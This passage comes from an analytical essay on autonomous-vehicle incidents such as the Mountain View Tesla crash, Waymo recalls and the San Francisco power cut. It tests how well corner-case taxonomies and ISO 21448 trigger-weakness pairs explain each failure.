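Five days later, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, left its lane on a freeway in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved wedge between the freeway and an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the steering error to limitations of the software that processed camera images, but says the exact reason is unknown. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost the lane line for a moment, or found a stronger line on the left.

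The evidence leaves room for three layers, each with its own repair:

| Possible reason | Layer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bright sun interfered with the camera | Sensor, physical level | Another type of sensor |
| The worn lane line looked unlike the training images | Content, domain level | Recordings of worn lines |
| The software misread lines that it could see | Method | A better lane model |

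The NTSB investigators found that the lines were "readily visible" and that the sun would have caused a person discomfort at most. These findings favour placing the failure in the method layer, but the investigators could not determine how the light affected the camera.

The car's automatic emergency braking failed too. It did not react because Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed it mainly to recognise vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, used only vehicle-shaped targets in its tests, at speeds of up to 45 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, did not brake or steer.

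The 2019 definition from Bolte and colleagues fits the Tempe crash closely, since the software failed to predict a relevant object in a relevant place. It fits the Mountain View crash poorly, because no other road user behaved unpredictably there and the car mispredicted the course of its own lane.

### A towed truck and a woman under a car

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were slow, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo writes that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow the tow truck's path.

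The temporal layer fits this failure better than the scene level, because the car mispredicted where the towed pickup truck would go next. The scene level is still a candidate, since a single image shows the truck in an odd position. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, so the event was probably an anomalous scenario, meaning both unfamiliar and dangerous. The label also helps identify a useful fix, which is recordings or simulations of vehicles towed at an angle.

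On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the robotaxi detected her and braked but still hit her, and it was unclear whether the software then recognised that she was underneath. The car moved forward again and dragged her. Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over.

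The failure could belong to the sensor layer, because a person under the car is out of view of most sensors. The temporal layer fits at least as well, because the car had detected her moments earlier and could have kept track of her. Pulling over is sensible after a light side collision, but the software applied that rule to the wrong kind of crash, and no layer covers that error.

### School buses and dark traffic lights

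American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for a bus, then drove past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause as an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature makes the car move on if it is holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicts what others intend to do, and the software then sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. Police issued 12 citations, but no collisions occurred.

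A stopped school bus is an ordinary sight, and the older software had not behaved this way, so the scene contains nothing unusual to classify under the content or temporal layers. This makes the case a public example of the failures in seemingly normal situations that Bogdoll found. It fits the method layer because the prediction method had changed, but Waymo repaired the priority rule, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying stopped for the bus.

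On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to a public hearing summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the decision. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose so quickly that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

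By Waymo's account, the cars recognised the dark traffic lights and knew what to do, but were held up in the queue for confirmation. No layer covers that delay, although the lights themselves could be assigned to the scene level as familiar objects in an unusual state. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many cars it has for each remote operator, so outsiders cannot check how far staffing explains the delay.

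### Water, closed lanes and a citywide stop in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. A flooded road would be a good example of a domain-level or scene-level corner case, but here the car detected the water and failed by deciding to slow down instead of stopping.

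In the same month, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

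The failure's layer depends on which part of that "and/or" is true. Breitenstein and colleagues give a construction site with many extra signs as an example of a collective anomaly, so a failure to recognise such a site belongs to the content layer. If the car recognised the cones but judged another hazard to be more important, the failure fits no layer.

By 29 June, Waymo had updated every affected car to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 6 November, a car also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on a freeway, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

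Incidents continued after the update, but these figures don't show whether it made them rarer, because the distance driven on freeways is unknown. Waymo changed recognition and priorities together, so the later incidents don't show which was at fault. In November, the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars and kept them off freeways while it worked on another remedy.

At least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that an unusual road scene caused the stoppage.

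### One event in nine fits cleanly

Under the strict rule, the nine events divide like this:

| Event | Layers that fit the stated cause | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Temporal, method | Pause in braking, distracted operator |
| Tesla, Mountain View | Sensor, content or method | Distracted driver |
| Towed pickup | Temporal | Nothing |
| Cruise dragging | Sensor, temporal | Rule to pull over |
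| School buses | Method | Priority rule |
| Power cut | None | Backlog of requests for confirmation |
| Flooded road | None | Choice of speed |
| Closed freeway lanes | Content | Priority among hazards |
| Wuhan | None | Unexplained system failure |

Three events fit one layer, three fit several, and three fit none. Only the towed pickup fits a single layer completely.

A looser rule would label whatever was unusual on the road, even if the car handled it correctly. The flood and the dark traffic lights would then both belong to the content layer. Of the nine events, five would fit one layer, three would fit several and one would fit none. Two careful people could therefore disagree on two events only because they interpret "fit" differently.

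The sample is small and far from random. Five of the nine events involve Waymo, partly because the company explains what went wrong in its recall filings. The proportions are weak evidence about self-driving failures in general, but the types of cause in the right-hand column show what the layers lack.

### What the layers leave out

Rules for choosing an action played a part in the Tempe crash, the Cruise dragging, the school bus incidents and the flood, and possibly in the closed lanes. The method layer covers learned models, not hand-written rules. If a network had chosen the car's speed at the flood, the same behaviour could be a method-layer corner case, so the category depends on how the company built its planner. Rösch and colleagues' taxonomy of trajectories handles this better because its causes include decision making and execution. It could classify the flood under decision making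 without anyone knowing whether a network or a rule chose the speed.

The categories also leave out maps and operating limits. As an interim measure after the flood, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related controls to keep cars off fast roads that might flood. That was a quick way to reduce the risk, but an engineer who looked up "domain level" would instead find advice on measuring how much images differ.

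Remote assistance is a different kind of gap, because detecting a corner case can create the problem. Bogdoll and colleagues note that companies often call for remote help as soon as the system detects a corner case or leaves its operational design domain. That works when requests come at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is 500 minutes of work per hour, which nine operators can handle. If a power cut makes every car request help six times an hour, the work rises to 6,000 minutes per hour and requires 100 operators. With only 20, most of the fleet would soon be waiting. Each request might still be easy to answer, and the recording from any single car would show only a dark traffic light.

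The layers describe the road, the sensors and the model, but not the person who is supposed to supervise the car. In Tempe, the operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and Uber had set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to be off whenever its software was driving. The NTSB found that Uber had no adequate way to deal with operators who trust the automation too much. A taxonomy of corner cases doesn't have to include supervision, but a company that used one without it to explain its crashes would leave out what the NTSB considered the probable cause in Tempe.

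A layer describes one event in one car, but the same software mistake can occur in many cars. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, and seven drove into closed lanes on the same day in May. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the failure was serious because of the number of cars involved, since 1,500 stalled robotaxis can block ambulances while one is a nuisance. To record this, engineers could include in the description of a corner case the number of cars that would fail in the same way within the same hour.

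### Pairing a trigger with a weakness

ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise without a defect, doesn't divide triggering conditions into layers. It connects a condition on the road with a weakness of the system, either an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. Eight of the nine events can be written that way:

| Event | Triggering condition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | A woman with a bicycle crosses away from a crosswalk | Specification: no provision for such pedestrians, and a pause in braking |
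| Tesla, Mountain View | A worn lane line, possibly bright sun | Performance: wrong prediction of the lane |
| Towed pickup | A truck towed backwards at an angle | Performance: wrong prediction of its motion |
| Cruise dragging | A collision leaves a person under the car | Performance: wrong type of collision; specification: pulling over |
| School buses | The car appears to be in a stopped bus's way | Specification: moving on outranks staying stopped |
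| Power cut | Hundreds of traffic lights go dark at once | Specification: requests for confirmation that don't suit a large fleet |
| Flooded road | Water on a fast road | Specification: slow down, but don't stop |
| Closed freeway lanes | Cones close a lane near another hazard | Specification: wrong priority; or performance: failure to recognise the zone |

Neither half is known for Wuhan. If the cause was a server or software fault, it would fall outside ISO 21448.

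The pairs cover failures better than the layers do and are more useful for repairing them. They can classify the flood, and the weakness in each pair shows what to change. The standard also considers foreseeable misuse, so it can account for the behavior of the driver in Mountain View.

However, the scheme achieves much of this by leaving the descriptions open. Two engineers could describe the same event differently, and anyone counting failures still has to group the descriptions. The categories also still overlap, since the Tempe crash involves several weaknesses. The line between an inadequate specification and a defect is debatable too. The school bus incidents began with a software release, so one engineer might call them a software fault under ISO 26262, while another might say the program did what its designers specified.

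The two approaches can work together. The layers could sort the entries in the middle column, with "a truck towed at an angle" at the scenario level and "water on a fast road" at the domain level. The layers would then no longer be needed to explain the failure.

### Disengagements and other crashes

A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the software gives up control. The NTSB describes how Uber's test operators classified their takeovers on a tablet before the Tempe crash. They pressed "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" otherwise, usually for odd behaviour by the software. While driving, they could also mark an interesting event outside the car, unusual behaviour by the software or a problem with the equipment. These three marks roughly correspond to the content and temporal layers, the method layer and the sensor layer. The operators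 could tell the three kinds of event apart without knowing the cause. The "Critical" button also recorded danger, which the layers don't.

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) annotates video clips in several columns instead of giving each clip a single label. Each clip contains one minor incident, such as running a red light, and the columns record the surroundings, the system's error, what the car was doing and how the system intervened. A clip can have an entry in each column, so overlap is not a problem.

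The taxonomy of adversarial elements that describes the Cruise crash also allows a crash to have several causes. At dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The taxonomy places this crash in five classes: driver, traffic agents, traffic infrastructure, software and ambient lighting. The NTSB likewise named several causes, including the truck driver's failure to yield, the Tesla driver's inattention and the design of Autopilot. A single category would have left out most of them. That is a good reason to treat overlap between categories as a problem for statistics but not necessarily for understanding a crash.

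A benchmark can classify corner cases without identifying their causes. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts 1,709 samples into 88 categories by what is visible, such as "car hits a curb". People would probably agree on most of these labels, but an engineer can't learn from them why the car hit the curb.

### Made for data, not for crash investigations

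The best defence of the layers is that they were designed for purposes other than separating real failures. Breitenstein and colleagues use the levels to choose detectors, and Bogdoll and colleagues want descriptions of corner cases mainly to build datasets and test models.

For these uses, overlap between categories does little harm. A clip of a pedestrian crossing in low sun should turn up in a search for either glare or pedestrians. The categories can also cover fewer kinds of failure, because collecting road images won't fix problems such as a shortage of remote operators.

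Crashes alone would be a poor basis for training data because so few are linked to errors by the car. *survAIval* (2023) cites 128 accidents involving self-driving cars in test operation between 2014 and 2018, of which at least 6%, or about eight, were directly linked to misbehaviour by the car. It calculates a rate of one such error per 775,335 km. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 24 million km to average one error for each of the 31 categories in Rösch and colleagues' taxonomy. Developers who need thousands of examples have to search for unusual scenes, stage them or simulate them, and the layers help them decide which scenes to choose.

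The defence is convincing for the towed pickup, where more varied data might have prevented both collisions. It is weaker for the flood, because the car had already detected the water. Data collection and crash investigation are also less separate than the defence suggests. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, developers who generate corner cases from scenarios mostly draw on experts' descriptions or accident reports. If a developer turned the Tempe report into a scenario of a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, a model could train on it thousands of times and learn to recognise her. The one-second pause in braking would remain in the software unless somebody had also recorded that part of the report.
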